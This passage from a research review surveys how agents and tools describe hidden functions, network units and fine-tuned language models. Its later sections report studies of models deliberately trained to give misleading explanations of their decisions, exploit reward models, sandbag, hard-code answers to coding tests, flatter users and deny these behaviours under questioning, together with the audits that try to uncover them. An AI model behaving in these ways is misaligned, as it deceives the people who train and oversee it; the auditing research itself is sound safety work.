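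*CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) is probably the closest successor, with a benchmark built from 1,114 Python functions. An agent gets ten input-output examples, can query the hidden function until it has seen 30, and has to write a program that does the same thing. Software then searches for an input on which the program and the hidden function give different outputs, instead of averaging the error. If the search finds one, the agent sees that input and can try again, but the agent can use this check only twice. The check is close to Angluin's equivalence query, although the software can miss a difference. Code like the agent's for the tanh function would fail as soon as the search tried an input such as 3.

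OpenAI's o3-mini did best, succeeding 52.7 per cent of the time, compared with 28.7 per cent for GPT-4o. These figures can't be compared directly with FIND's, since the functions are different and the standard is stricter. They are also more than a year old, and the models tested are far from the current frontier.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tests recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, on the reverse problem, in which the agent receives a concept and has to find the sparse-autoencoder feature that represents it. The best agent scored 92.9 on a measure of whether the chosen feature responds to the concept and not to contrasting texts, while expert-chosen features scored 98.9. This suggests that current agents are good at matching features to given concepts, but the benchmark doesn't test whether they would notice where a rule fails, for example for South America.

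A rerun of FIND would also have to deal with memorisation. Haklay and colleagues found signs that Claude Opus 4.1 had memorised published findings about at least one of the tasks they gave it. FIND's functions and their rules have been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen them in training. The benchmark's software can easily generate new numeric and string functions, but the relations would take more work because someone would have to think of new exceptions.

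## Whether choosing one's own queries helps

In FIND, choosing its own queries helped GPT-4 describe relations but not concepts. In theory, choosing the inputs can help a lot. For example, repeated halving finds a threshold among a million values in 20 queries. But a language model benefits only if it picks informative inputs and draws the right conclusions from the answers.

### Random examples against experiments

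In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o three kinds of hidden rule to work out:

- programs that turn a list of whole numbers into a single number;
- 46 formal languages, such as the set of strings with some number of A's followed by the same number of B's;
- an equation from economics, which gives a basket of goods the score $U = (\sum_i a_i x_i^r)^{1/r}$, where $x_i$ is the quantity of good $i$. The weights $a_i$ and the exponent $r$ are hidden, and a query shows only which of two baskets scores higher.

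In the first condition, GPT-4o read between 2 and 100 random examples and then described the rule. The researchers compared it with Bayesian inference, which gives each candidate rule a probability and updates it after each example. With very few examples, GPT-4o did better on programs and languages, perhaps because it could draw on general knowledge. But its scores levelled off at about 10 examples, while the Bayesian procedure kept improving.

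In the second condition, GPT-4o started with 10 random examples and could then make its own queries for up to 50 rounds. Its scores were higher, and they kept rising with more queries on all three kinds of rule. In one of the languages, every string has some number of A's, the same number of B's and twice as many C's. GPT-4o first guessed that the numbers of A's and B's could differ, then tried strings in which they did, and the function rejected them. More examples from the language could not have corrected this mistake, because the looser rule fits all of them too.

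Geng and colleagues also examined 20 very poor answers for each kind of rule, all produced without queries, and found two common mistakes. In *overcomplication*, the model reads too much into the examples and proposes a needlessly complex rule. In *overlooking*, it ignores some of the examples or settles for a vague rule without checking it. Overcomplication accounted for 17 of the 20 failures on programs, and overlooking for 16 of the 20 on equations. On languages, 8 failures were overcomplication, 11 were overlooking and one was neither. Making queries helped less on complex programs than on simple ones, but more on complex equations than on simple ones. Queries may therefore reduce overlooking more than overcomplication.

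### Learning from another run's experiments

GPT-4o might do better with its own queries because they are more informative than random ones, or because it learns something by making them. To separate these explanations, Geng and colleagues borrowed a *yoked* design from psychology, in which one group of people runs experiments and a second group only reads the results. A fresh run of GPT-4o read the queries and answers from an earlier run, and did worse than that run on all three kinds of rule.

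The queries were not especially informative to other learners either. The Bayesian procedure did not consistently learn more from them than from random examples. Llama-3.3-70B did about as well with GPT-4o's queries as with random examples, or slightly better, and it did best with its own queries.

Geng and colleagues conclude that a query is most useful to the model that chose it, because it tests a hypothesis that model already has. That is plausible, but the yoked run also lacked the written analysis that the original run produced between queries, so the extra reasoning may explain some of the gap. In a separate comparison, letting GPT-4o analyse the evidence freely every five queries raised its score from 43.4 to 50.8 on programs and from 24.1 to 34.7 on languages. Having a model analyse another run's queries as they arrive would show how much choosing the queries contributes.

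### Twenty hidden functions

In a LessWrong post from the winter of 2025–26, Wu, Zhang and Zhang introduced BBQ-Bench and tested ten models on it, most of them newer than GPT-4o. The benchmark has ten functions on numbers and ten on strings, including a test for prime numbers, a cubic polynomial and a simple cipher. In each round, a model makes some queries, updates its notes (at most 300 words) and predicts the outputs for several test inputs. It solves the function if every prediction is right, and it has 20 rounds for a string function or 30 for a numerical one.

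Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 92.5 per cent, and several models beat the 12 first-year MIT students who tried the same functions. Gemini 3 Pro worked out $6x^3 - 9x^2 + 2x + 3$ from four queries, the minimum for a cubic with arbitrary coefficients, since there are four to find. However, infinitely many other functions pass through the same four points, so the model must have relied on the assumption that the function was a cubic, which happened to be right. If the coefficients are also assumed to be small whole numbers, one query is enough, because $x = 1{,}000$ returns 5,991,002,003, from which all four can be read off. On a function that tests whether a number is above 58, Gemini 3 Pro identified that the output never fell as the input rose, then found the threshold by repeated halving.

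The scores are rough because each model attempted each of the 20 functions only two to eight times. Gemini 3 Pro's 92.5 per cent is 74 successes in 80 attempts, four per function.

The test inputs also revealed some of the answers. For example, one function returns 1 if a string contains "ab". GPT-5.1 favoured a hypothesis about repeated letters until it saw the test inputs, many of which contained "ab", and then switched to the correct rule. Wu and colleagues found many similar cases. The students wrote out their answers instead of predicting test outputs, so they may not have had the same hints.

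### A false rule that survives twenty queries

A common failure in BBQ-Bench, which Wu and colleagues call confirmation bias, was settling on a false rule too early. A model would find a pattern after a few queries, then choose further queries that could only confirm it.

One function moves the alphabetically first letter of a string forward by one place, the second by two, and so on. GPT-4.1 kept trying strings that were in alphabetical order, and concluded that the shift depended on a letter's position in the string. The two rules agree for sorted strings: "ace" becomes "beh" under both. They differ for "eca", which becomes "heb" under the true rule and "fed" under the false one. Near the end of its 20 queries, GPT-4.1 tried an unsorted string, but it did not revise its rule when the output contradicted it.

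GPT-5.1, a stronger model, made a similar mistake on a function that counts letters that come later in the alphabet than their neighbours. It concluded early that only repetitions mattered, so it queried strings made largely of a's and b's. After 100 queries, its main observation was still about the substring "ab".

On the letter-shifting function, GPT-4.1 did worse with more data. Wu and colleagues ran this case many more times and counted how many guesses at the rule were correct. All three conditions included a few examples supplied to the model.

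| Condition | Correct guesses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Given examples only | 13 of 200 | 6.5% |
| Own queries, with notes | 4 of 182 | 2.2% |
| Own queries, without notes | 1 of 219 | 0.5% |

Removing the notes did not help, which suggests that the problem was not a bad hypothesis carried in them from round to round. The only success without notes came before the model had made a query. Wu and colleagues conclude that the extra data itself led GPT-4.1 to fit its rule to accidental patterns.

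These figures are for single guesses, but a run with queries includes many guesses. Four of the ten runs with notes succeeded within 20 queries, whereas 20 fresh guesses from the given examples, each with a 6.5 per cent chance of being correct, would include at least one correct guess about 74 per cent of the time. For this model on this function, making fresh guesses would have worked better than experimenting. However, this is only one function, and GPT-4.1 was among the weaker models in the test.

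### One variable at a time

If agents fail because they choose poor queries, making them choose better ones should help. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 174 hidden equations such as $A + B/C$, each with three to five variables. The agent sets the variables and sees the result.

The standard advice to science students is to change one variable at a time. For example, when $A = 2$, $B = 6$ and $C = 3$, the expression $A + B/C$ equals 4. If an agent raises $A$ to 3 and $C$ to 6 together, the value stays at 4 because the two effects cancel. The agents changed a single variable in only 21.6 per cent of their exploration steps without guidance or worked examples, compared with 91.6 per cent with step-by-step guidance.

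The share of equations solved rose much less, from 16.1 per cent for the best of the seven models without guidance or worked examples (GPT-4o) to 24.7 per cent for the best with guidance (Llama-3.3-70B). This increase overstates the effect of better queries, because the guidance also covered reasoning and included a checker that reported whether the agent's equation was correct. No model solved more than 29 per cent of the equations in any condition.

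Another condition comes closer to isolating the effect of the data. Knežević and colleagues collected observations in advance, changing one variable at a time, and gave them to the models as if the models had run the experiments themselves. The paper describes consistent improvements for five of the seven models, but its table does not show them. Across models and prompts, success rose in 8 of 21 comparisons, fell in 8 and stayed the same in 5. These models, all from 2024 or earlier, often failed to find the equation even when the data made it fairly easy.

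The models also tended to stick with their early hypotheses. In its unguided runs, Qwen2.5-32B repeated an earlier hypothesis about 44 per cent of the time. Knežević and colleagues see this as possible confirmation bias, although a model would also repeat itself if it couldn't generate a better hypothesis.

### Programs that have to fit the whole record

An agent can ignore contradictory evidence more easily if its hypothesis is a sentence. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, make the agent write its hypothesis as a program instead. They call the approach *interactive program induction*, and it works as a loop:

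1. The agent writes a program that predicts what each action will do.
2. Software runs the program on every observation so far and lists the wrong predictions.
3. The agent revises the program, then searches within it for a plan or a useful experiment.
4. The software carries out the plan one action at a time, and stops as soon as a prediction is wrong.

FIND's GPT-4 agent would have failed the second step, because it put a drop in the wrong place even though its record contained the right outputs. In one of Schema's tests without that step, the agent revised its program to fit the current level of a game. The revision improved predictions for that level but lowered accuracy on the whole history from 97.7 to 65.2 per cent.

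Schema's agents play games whose rules they have to discover. On the ten hardest public games in ARC-AGI-3, the full system scored 72.9 with Claude Opus 4.8, on a scale that rewards finishing levels in few actions. The score fell to 62.3 without the check against past observations, and to 58.8 when the agent wrote its hypotheses in prose. It fell most, to 52.4, when the agent didn't stop after a wrong prediction.

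Some of the games in another benchmark, DiG-bench, are closer to describing a black box. In one, the agent tests whether strings of its choice satisfy a hidden rule, then classifies new strings, losing a life for each mistake. With GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort, Schema won 19 of the 21 public games and lost 34 lives, while the same model in a basic set-up won 11 games and lost 96 lives. At maximum effort, Schema won all 21 games and the basic set-up won 19, so a strong model with enough time can win most of these games without Schema.

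These scores measure success in the game, and an agent can win without a complete account of the rules. Writing a program does not guarantee a complete account either. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o state its hypotheses in Python, its score on list programs fell from 43.4 to 19.2. Schema uses much newer models and tests each program against the record.

### Agents on image units

In a real network nobody knows the rule in advance, and often several features of the exemplars could explain a unit's response. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, a vision-language model (GPT-4V) with tools, which can test these features separately. MAIA writes short Python programs that run a unit on any image, fetch the 15 ImageNet images that activate the unit most, generate new images and edit existing ones.

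MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes one of MAIA's investigations. A unit's exemplars showed people in formal clothes, with close-ups of chins and necks. MAIA used new images to test whether the unit responded to facial expressions, chins or neckties. Adding a bow tie to a picture of a face raised the unit's activation. It would have been hard to tell this from the exemplars alone, because chins and ties tend to appear in them together.

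Shaham and colleagues compared MAIA with MILAN on 100 units from each of three vision networks. Human experts also described a quarter of the units, using MAIA's tools. The scoring worked as follows:

1. For each description, GPT-4 writes seven image prompts that should activate the unit and seven unrelated ones.
2. The prompts from all three sources go into one pool of 42.
3. For each description, another copy of GPT-4 picks the seven prompts in the pool that fit it best and the seven that fit it worst.
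4. An image generator draws the pictures, and the unit runs on them.

The shared pool can expose an incomplete description. If a unit responds to trains and dogs but MILAN's label is "trains", a dog prompt from another source may be among the seven that fit MILAN's label worst, and its picture will still activate the unit. But if all three sources miss the dogs, the pool will contain no dog prompts.

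MAIA's descriptions predicted activations better than MILAN's in all three networks, and often about as well as the experts'. The results were similar on *synthetic neurons*, which are planted functions for images. Shaham and colleagues built them from an existing detector that can detect any concept named in text. Each neuron's activation is the detector's probability that a chosen concept is in the image, so the correct description is known.

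This does not show how much the experiments contributed, because MAIA also has a much more capable interpreter than MILAN. In the human ratings by Oikarinen and colleagues, MAIA scored lower than CLIP-Dissect, which runs no experiments of its own. MAIA is also expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* reports that describing 100 units cost about $65 in a ResNet-50 and $116 in a vision transformer, partly because about 10 of the ResNet units and 20 of the transformer units got no description on the first run.

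MAIA also showed confirmation bias. It sometimes wrongly confirmed its first hypothesis, or drew a conclusion from very few images. As a partial remedy, it can use a new instance of GPT-4V, whose input excludes the earlier experiments, to describe the images. Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA still needed human steering.

### Agents on language-model features

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, test whether experiments improve a label that the same model wrote from top exemplars. For each hypothesis, their agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It runs them, scores the hypothesis on seven measures and revises it, up to four times.

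A revised description ranked first for 64 per cent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet (on only 60 features). These win rates are weak evidence that the revisions were better, because each original label was ranked against up to four revisions. If all five were equally good and ranked at random, a revision would come first 80 per cent of the time. The agent also used the same seven measures to decide what to revise.

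The individual cases are more persuasive. One feature's original label described "knowledge and understanding" in technology and troubleshooting. After the tests, all four revised labels mentioned informal French, which the original had missed. Another feature seemed to respond both to code and equations and to scientific or medical language. No single description clearly fit best, so the agent reported the feature as polysemantic. Most improvements came in the first one or two rounds.

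A second agent, DAFI, uses a score that penalises both descriptions that miss and descriptions that are too broad. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, define it as

$$S = \frac{2 \cdot \text{Act} \cdot \text{Bnd}}{\text{Act} + \text{Bnd}},$$

where Act is the share of texts fitting the description that activate the feature, and Bnd is the share of near misses that leave it inactive. If 90 per cent of the fitting texts activate a feature but only 60 per cent of the near misses leave it inactive, the score is 0.72. Neither part checks for unrelated texts that also activate the feature, so a description that is too narrow can still score well.

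On 100 features of a small language model, DAFI averaged 91.4 per cent on this score, compared with 78.3 per cent for SAGE, the earlier agent that tests several hypotheses per feature. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, reached 94.0 per cent on 25 features but used more than 17 times as many tokens as DAFI. DAFI probably has an advantage over SAGE because it gets feedback on this kind of score while it works.

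### The same model with and without experiments

Haklay and colleagues ran a comparison that, unlike those above, both holds the interpreter fixed and judges the result by an outside standard. The interpreter, Claude Opus 4.1, had to explain the roles of components in six *circuits* for which experts had already published explanations. A circuit is a group of attention heads and other parts that together carry out a task, such as working out who received a gift. Claude used white-box tools, but the comparison also applies to black-box agents.

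The agent started with results from ten prompts and designed further experiments, making about 14 tool calls per component. In the one-pass version, the same model received a standard set of results from the same tools and wrote its explanation immediately. GPT-5 then compared each explanation with the published ones. The two versions did about equally well, and neither consistently matched the experts.

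The agent could match published findings without having discovered anything. Without running any experiments, Claude could list the components of the best-known circuit and their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of prior knowledge of this circuit. For another circuit, Claude guessed an explanation close to the published one. Few circuits have published explanations, and the plausible roles are limited, so a well-informed guess can match much of a published explanation.

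Haklay and colleagues tested whether Claude used the evidence at all by mixing the experimental results for the best-known circuit with shuffled ones. Accuracy fell substantially once shuffled results made up more than 70 per cent of the mixture, so memory alone does not explain the scores. With fewer shuffled results, accuracy barely changed, either because Claude was partly relying on memory or because it could still make out the pattern.

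They also tried a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. On this test, the experts' groupings of heads scored higher than the agent's in all five circuits, and both scored higher than random groupings. The agent's average score was higher than the one-pass version's in two circuits and lower in three.

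### When good starting examples matter more

Both of Haklay and colleagues' systems started with informative results, which may be why further experiments added so little. The same was true of concepts in FIND.

Liu and colleagues measured the value of starting examples for DAFI by comparing a version that began with exemplars from a large collection of texts with one that had none. The second version instead inserted the tokens of the model's vocabulary one at a time into a very short template to see which ones activated the feature.

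| Starting evidence | Score at the start | Score after refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplars from a large collection | 82.1% | 91.4% |
| Single tokens in a short template | 72.7% | 88.5% |

Refinement reduced the exemplars' advantage from 9.4 to 2.9 percentage points. An agent can therefore largely make up for a poor start, at least when it can search the vocabulary systematically. FIND's agents had no such search, which is probably one reason they did much worse without examples.

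Starting examples matter most when the behaviour is rare. If a feature is active on one text in 10,000, an agent that tries 100 random texts has about a 1 per cent chance of activating it. Until the feature activates, the agent has nothing on which to base a hypothesis. A mechanical scan of a large collection supplies these first examples, and MAIA often began its investigations that way.

Experiments help more once the agent has a few relevant examples that fit several different rules. One or two well-chosen queries can then decide between the rules, as in the cases of the bow tie, the unequal A's and B's, and the choice between a capital and a country's largest city. An agent that only looks for more support for the rule it already has in mind gains nothing from choosing its own queries, as with GPT-4.1's sorted strings.

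Local exceptions are hard to find with either approach. Exemplars chosen for strong activation will rarely include an input where the unit unexpectedly stays inactive, and an agent whose rule has passed every test has no reason to try an exception such as Peru. One possible remedy is to require the agent, after it has settled on a description, to use some of its queries on inputs unlike any it has tried.

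## Describing the decisions of whole models

Unlike a neuron, a language model can explain its own answers, although the explanation may be false. To test how useful such explanations and other kinds of evidence are, researchers train models to follow a known rule or habit, then check whether a method can recover it.

### Decision trees inside language models

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) built 720 such models by fine-tuning (further training) copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Each model answers one kind of yes-or-no question: whether to buy a car, watch a film, or violate a safety policy. Every input gives values for ten fields. Five have two possible values, such as black or white for a car's colour, and five are numbers, such as its price.

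The answers follow a randomly generated *decision tree*, which tests one field after another until it reaches an answer. Depths range from 1 to 4. A depth-3 tree uses three of the ten fields, and the other seven have no effect. For example, one path through such a tree leads to "yes" if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

A third of the models also learned to add a faithful reason after each answer, naming the fields and thresholds that decided it. Another third learned to give a confident but misleading reason, taken from a second tree that uses entirely different fields. The rest learned to give only the answer.

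Zhong and colleagues tested each method on a model in the same way:

1. They draw ten inputs at random from a set of 100 and record the model's answers.
2. GPT-5.1, the *extractor*, reads these ten queries and writes a rule in words. In some conditions it also receives one further kind of evidence, such as the output of a white-box tool.
3. GPT-4.1, the *applier*, uses the written rule to predict the model's answers to the other 90 inputs.
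4. The score is the share of these predictions that are correct.

The table gives the scores for models that learned no explanations. Guessing would score about 50 per cent.

| Method | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor with queries alone | 94.4% | 83.9% | 64.5% | 57.2% | 75.0% |
| Search over decision trees, same queries | 97.3% | 86.6% | 66.2% | 58.2% | 77.1% |
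| Extractor with queries and relevance patching | 96.6% | 90.4% | 70.9% | 60.8% | 79.7% |

Ten queries are nearly enough for a rule with one field but far too few for a rule with four. A depth-4 tree ends in 16 branches, each with its own answer. If all the branches are equally common, ten random inputs reach 7.6 of them on average. An investigator who knew every test in the tree, but not the answers at the ends of its branches, would have to guess on about half of the new inputs and would get about 74 per cent right overall. Much of the decline with depth therefore comes from a lack of evidence that better reasoning could not make up for.

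### What the right class of rules is worth

The tree search in the table uses no language model. It samples decision trees that agree with all ten answers and predicts each new answer by a majority vote among them. It averaged 77.1 per cent, compared with 75.0 per cent for the extractor on the same queries.

The 90 per cent confidence intervals overlap (74.9 to 79.3 for the search and 72.7 to 77.3 for the extractor), so this comparison alone does not show which is better. However, the search also did better on the models with faithful explanations (76.3 against 73.0 per cent) and on those with misleading ones (78.5 against 75.0), when neither method saw the explanations. Because the search did better in three separate sets of 240 models, its advantage of about 3 percentage points is probably real.

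The search's advantage may not come entirely from knowing that the rule is a tree. The extractor has to choose one rule, whereas the search keeps many candidates and combines their votes, which usually makes predictions more reliable when evidence is limited. But voting predicts answers without producing one rule to read, which is a drawback for anyone who wants a description.

The search's assumption about the class of rules is also known to be correct, because Zhong and colleagues planted the trees. An investigator of a real model would have to guess the class, and a wrong guess can lose more than 3 points. The bracket grammar, for example, was exactly right on well-matched strings but wrong on most of the ill-matched ones tried.

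### What a look inside the model adds

Relevance patching (RelP) is a white-box method that uses gradients to trace the model's preference for "yes" or "no" back to the input and scores each field's contribution. It raised the extractor's average by 4.7 points, more than any other white-box tool. With three queries instead of ten, its lead was about 10 points. But on the models with misleading explanations, RelP scored 78.7 per cent and the tree search 78.5, so the right assumption about the rule helped about as much there as access to the model's internals.

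RelP was better at showing which fields mattered than at predicting answers. Zhong and colleagues compared the fields named in each extracted rule with the true ones, using F1, which penalises both missing and extra fields. At depth 4, RelP raised F1 from 34.0 to 56.7 per cent but accuracy only from 57.2 to 60.8 per cent, because someone who knows the four fields still has to work out the thresholds and the 16 answers.

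Three other white-box approaches did no better than queries alone, averaging between 73.3 and 74.9 per cent. They were the logit lens (which shows the words an intermediate layer favours), features from sparse autoencoders, and circuit tracing. To find out why, Zhong and colleagues analysed the scores the tools gave to the five two-valued fields in the car models. Whether a field was in the rule explained 55.5 per cent of the variation in RelP's scores, beyond what the field's name and value explained. For the logit lens the figure was 2.3 per cent, while the identity of the field explained 46.8 per cent. Its scores mostly reflected which field was being scored, such as the car's colour, whether or not that field affected the decision.

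All the agents received random queries, so *Pando* doesn't show how well a black-box agent could do by choosing its own. An agent could change one field at a time and see whether the answer changes, which would give it some of the same information as RelP.

### A limit on white-box gains

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a white-box tool can add. Let $D$ be the queries with their answers, $V$ the model's explanation of itself, and $W$ the tool's output. Let $X$ be a new input and $Y$ the model's answer to it. Call the accuracy of the best possible predictor $A_{\text{black}}$ if it has only $D$ and $V$, and $A_{\text{white}}$ if it has $W$ as well. The gain cannot be negative, since a predictor can always ignore the tool, and it has an upper limit:

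$$A_{\text{white}} - A_{\text{black}} \le \sqrt{\frac{I}{2}}.$$

The *conditional mutual information* $I$ measures how much the tool's output $W$ reduces uncertainty about the answer $Y$ for someone who already has the queries, the explanation and the new input. If the explanation states the whole rule truthfully, no uncertainty remains, so $I$ is zero and no white-box tool can improve the best prediction.

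The proof uses the fact that the best predictor always picks the more likely answer. Suppose the black-box evidence makes "yes" 60 per cent likely, so the predictor says "yes" and is right 60 per cent of the time. A tool's output then moves the probability of "yes" to 75 per cent in half of the cases and 45 per cent in the other half. The predictor switches to "no" in the second half, and is right 75 and 55 per cent of the time, or 65 per cent on average. This is a gain of 5 points, while the probability shifted by an average of 15. The gain can never exceed the average shift, and Pinsker's inequality limits that shift in terms of $I$. In this example the bound allows a gain of 15.5 points, about three times the actual gain.

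The bound does not strictly apply to the experiment because it assumes an ideal predictor. GPT-5.1 was not ideal, since the tree search extracted more from the same queries. A tool that adds no new information could still help an imperfect extractor by directing it to evidence it had not used. The 4.7 points that RelP added therefore do not measure how much information the queries lacked.

### Explanations from the model itself

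Zhong and colleagues obtained a model's explanation by starting its reply with its own answer and the word "because", then letting it write the next ten tokens. On the models with faithful explanations, this raised the extractor's accuracy from 73.0 to 81.8 per cent, the highest average in the main experiment. RelP, the best white-box tool, reached 79.4 per cent on the same models. The intervals overlap, but a truthful explanation is evidently at least as useful as RelP, and an investigator can get it without access to the model's internals.

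Misleading explanations lowered accuracy only from 75.0 to 73.1 per cent, possibly because the extractor also had the ten real answers. They still misled it somewhat, as it named fields from the false rule 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with 15.2 per cent expected by chance.

An investigator studying an unfamiliar model doesn't know which kind of explanation it gives. But if the explanation names a rule, the investigator can test it by running the model on new inputs, changing the fields named in the rule and keeping the others fixed. Such an explanation is a useful source of hypotheses even when it is poor evidence on its own.

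Training can make explanations more faithful. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained language models to name the features of an input that influenced their answers. They derived the training explanations by altering inputs and checking whether the answers changed. Even when these explanations described an earlier version of the model, or a similarly behaving model from another family, the trained model's own explanations often matched its current behaviour better than the behaviour described in training. This happened when the training explanations still correlated sufficiently with the model's current behaviour. The misleading explanations in *Pando* share no field with the true rule, so they probably don't meet that condition.

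In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained for self-description more directly. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model, each with a known behaviour, then trained one small add-on (an *adapter*) that makes any copy describe its own behaviour. The adapter also works on new models derived from the same original, but attaching it requires access to their weights.

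One test used a model trained to exploit flaws in *reward models*, the systems that grade a language model's answers during training. The model had 52 habits that served this aim. Its answers to 100 general questions disclosed 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it. None of the answers stated the aim behind the habits.

The reports can also be false. Shenoy and colleagues tested two models that *sandbag*, or deliberately perform below their ability. With the adapter, these models described some kind of sandbagging in 33.0 per cent of their responses, but comparable models that do not sandbag also falsely described it in 15.8 per cent of theirs.

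### Auditing models for planted behaviours

*Alignment audits* are closer to practice than a rule over ten fields, which has a small, known set of inputs, because the auditor can write any text and has to find out whether the model has some unwanted behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for such audits, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some flatter every user, while others favour Russia's interests in policy discussions or give only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic.

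They planted the behaviours by training half the models on example conversations that showed the behaviour and half on invented documents that described it. They then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train all the models not to admit the behaviour when questioned.

The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It chats with the target, sometimes using an extra tool, and then makes ten guesses. The audit succeeds if any guess describes the behaviour, which is a lenient standard. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for each model and tool.

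With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. Three other black-box techniques used different input formats, which let the agent write the start of the model's reply, have the model write the user's next message, or have the model continue raw text outside any conversation. When the agent had to use these techniques unaided, success stayed at about 35 per cent. In two thirds of the audits that offered raw text, the agent never tried it. When a second language model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at once and returned all the results, success rose to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent. Raw text was the most effective format.

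These gains depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Raw text with automatic prompts succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents, probably because the models partly reproduced text like their training documents. On models that had learned it from conversations and been trained more strongly not to admit it, the tools succeeded 22.2 per cent of the time on average, and none improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

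### Which behaviours the auditors missed

Behaviours that show up in ordinary answers, such as flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond with the user, were the easiest to find. With chat alone, the agent also identified, in 60 of 64 audits, the animal welfare models, which withhold information that might lead to harm to animals.

With chat alone, the agent often missed behaviours that need a particular context. One model expresses scepticism about regulating AI only when discussing specific legislation, and the agent found this in 1 of 16 audits. It also hardly ever found the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers, since it had no reason to claim to be one. Making the model write the user's messages solved this second problem. Some of the invented users mentioned that they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different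 companies. It succeeded in 15 of 16 audits for one of these models and 14 of 16 for another.

Agents also failed when they had the right evidence. One model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Summaries of test conversations described this directly, but agents mistook it for ordinary sycophancy. Another model hard-codes the expected answers to impossible programming problems. A white-box tool pointed to input and output formats in programming contests, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of testing for hard-coding.

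### When white-box tools helped

White-box tools helped on the models that were easiest to audit. For those that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against admissions, average success rose from 40.2 per cent with chat alone to 46.9 per cent with a white-box tool. For AI regulation, features from a sparse autoencoder raised successful audits from 1 to 8 out of 16, and a model that describes activations in words raised them to 14, but a black-box tool with automatic prompts reached 15.

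For the models with the stronger training, white-box tools lowered success by 3 to 4 points on average. One tool, which altered the target's activations to make it more honest, reduced success across all models to 22.3 per cent. The altered models often output confessions to faults they didn't have, which led the agents to pursue false leads.

Shenoy and colleagues report a 59 per cent success rate on AuditBench with their adapter, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool and 44 per cent for the best existing white-box tool. These figures appear to predate a correction by Sheshadri and colleagues, who fixed a fault in the training data, retrained the affected models and reran their experiments. The 59 per cent is therefore not directly comparable with the corrected 58.0 per cent for raw text.

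White-box tools had seemed more important a year earlier. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an agent that investigated a model with a hidden goal. The reward-exploiting model that Shenoy and colleagues tested was based on this one. The agent found the goal 13 per cent of the time when working alone, and 42 per cent when many agents worked in parallel and another agent combined their findings. This helped because single agents tended to fixate on their early hypotheses, as they also do on toy functions. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the model's training data were key to success.

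These results don't necessarily conflict with AuditBench. A goal behind dozens of habits is harder to infer from conversations than a single habit is, and AuditBench's agents could not search the training data. Anthropic also developed and tested its agent on the same model, so the success rates may be too high.

A second Anthropic agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel to look for anything concerning, and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. It produced many suspicious transcripts, which a person had to review to find the real problems.

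A black-box test can also miss behaviour that another black-box test would find. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) tests for bias by altering a model's activations, and this method often indicated substantial bias where a standard input-output test showed little. Changing the inputs in a different way also revealed bias, so the standard test had failed because of the inputs it used and could be corrected using only the model's outputs.

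### Describing the difference between two models

Developers often have an older version of a model to compare with. This makes the task easier, since anything the two versions have in common can be left out of the description. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, do this using only the text that the two models write:

1. Run both models on the same 1,000 prompts, taken from real conversations between users and chatbots.
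2. Have a language model list the differences between each pair of responses.
3. Group similar differences together, and summarise each group as a hypothesis of the form "model A does this more than model B".
4. Test each hypothesis on 500 new prompts.

The test gives two numbers. *Frequency* is the share of prompts on which another language model judges that one response shows more of the behaviour than the other. *Accuracy* is the share of those prompts on which the hypothesis correctly predicts which model's response that is.

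One model was trained on risky financial advice, which tends to make a model harmful in other areas too. The method produced the hypothesis that this model "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful". The hypothesis had an accuracy of 100 per cent but a frequency of only 3.4 per cent (17 of the 500 prompts). A single score that combined the two numbers could have ranked it below a trivial difference in style. The method also detected that the model's responses were much shorter (68 tokens on average, compared with 496).

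Another model had learned to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Neither this method nor an alternative based on sparse autoencoders found the assumption. Both instead identified side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers. Kempf and colleagues checked the responses afterwards and found that the model never stated the assumption. Few of the prompts gave it an opportunity to act on the assumption, and even then it did so rarely and inconsistently.

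The method also works on commercial models. It found an undocumented increase in the use of tables between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A direct count confirmed this, with tables in 0.7 per cent of one version's responses and 13.9 per cent of the other's.

If a model's interface also gives word probabilities, investigators can compare two models on text that neither generated. *BehaviorBox* (2025) groups words by context, finds the groups where one model predicts the text better than the other, and labels them. The probabilities give evidence about every word in the text, whereas a sampled response shows only the word that was sampled.

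### From planted behaviours to deployed models

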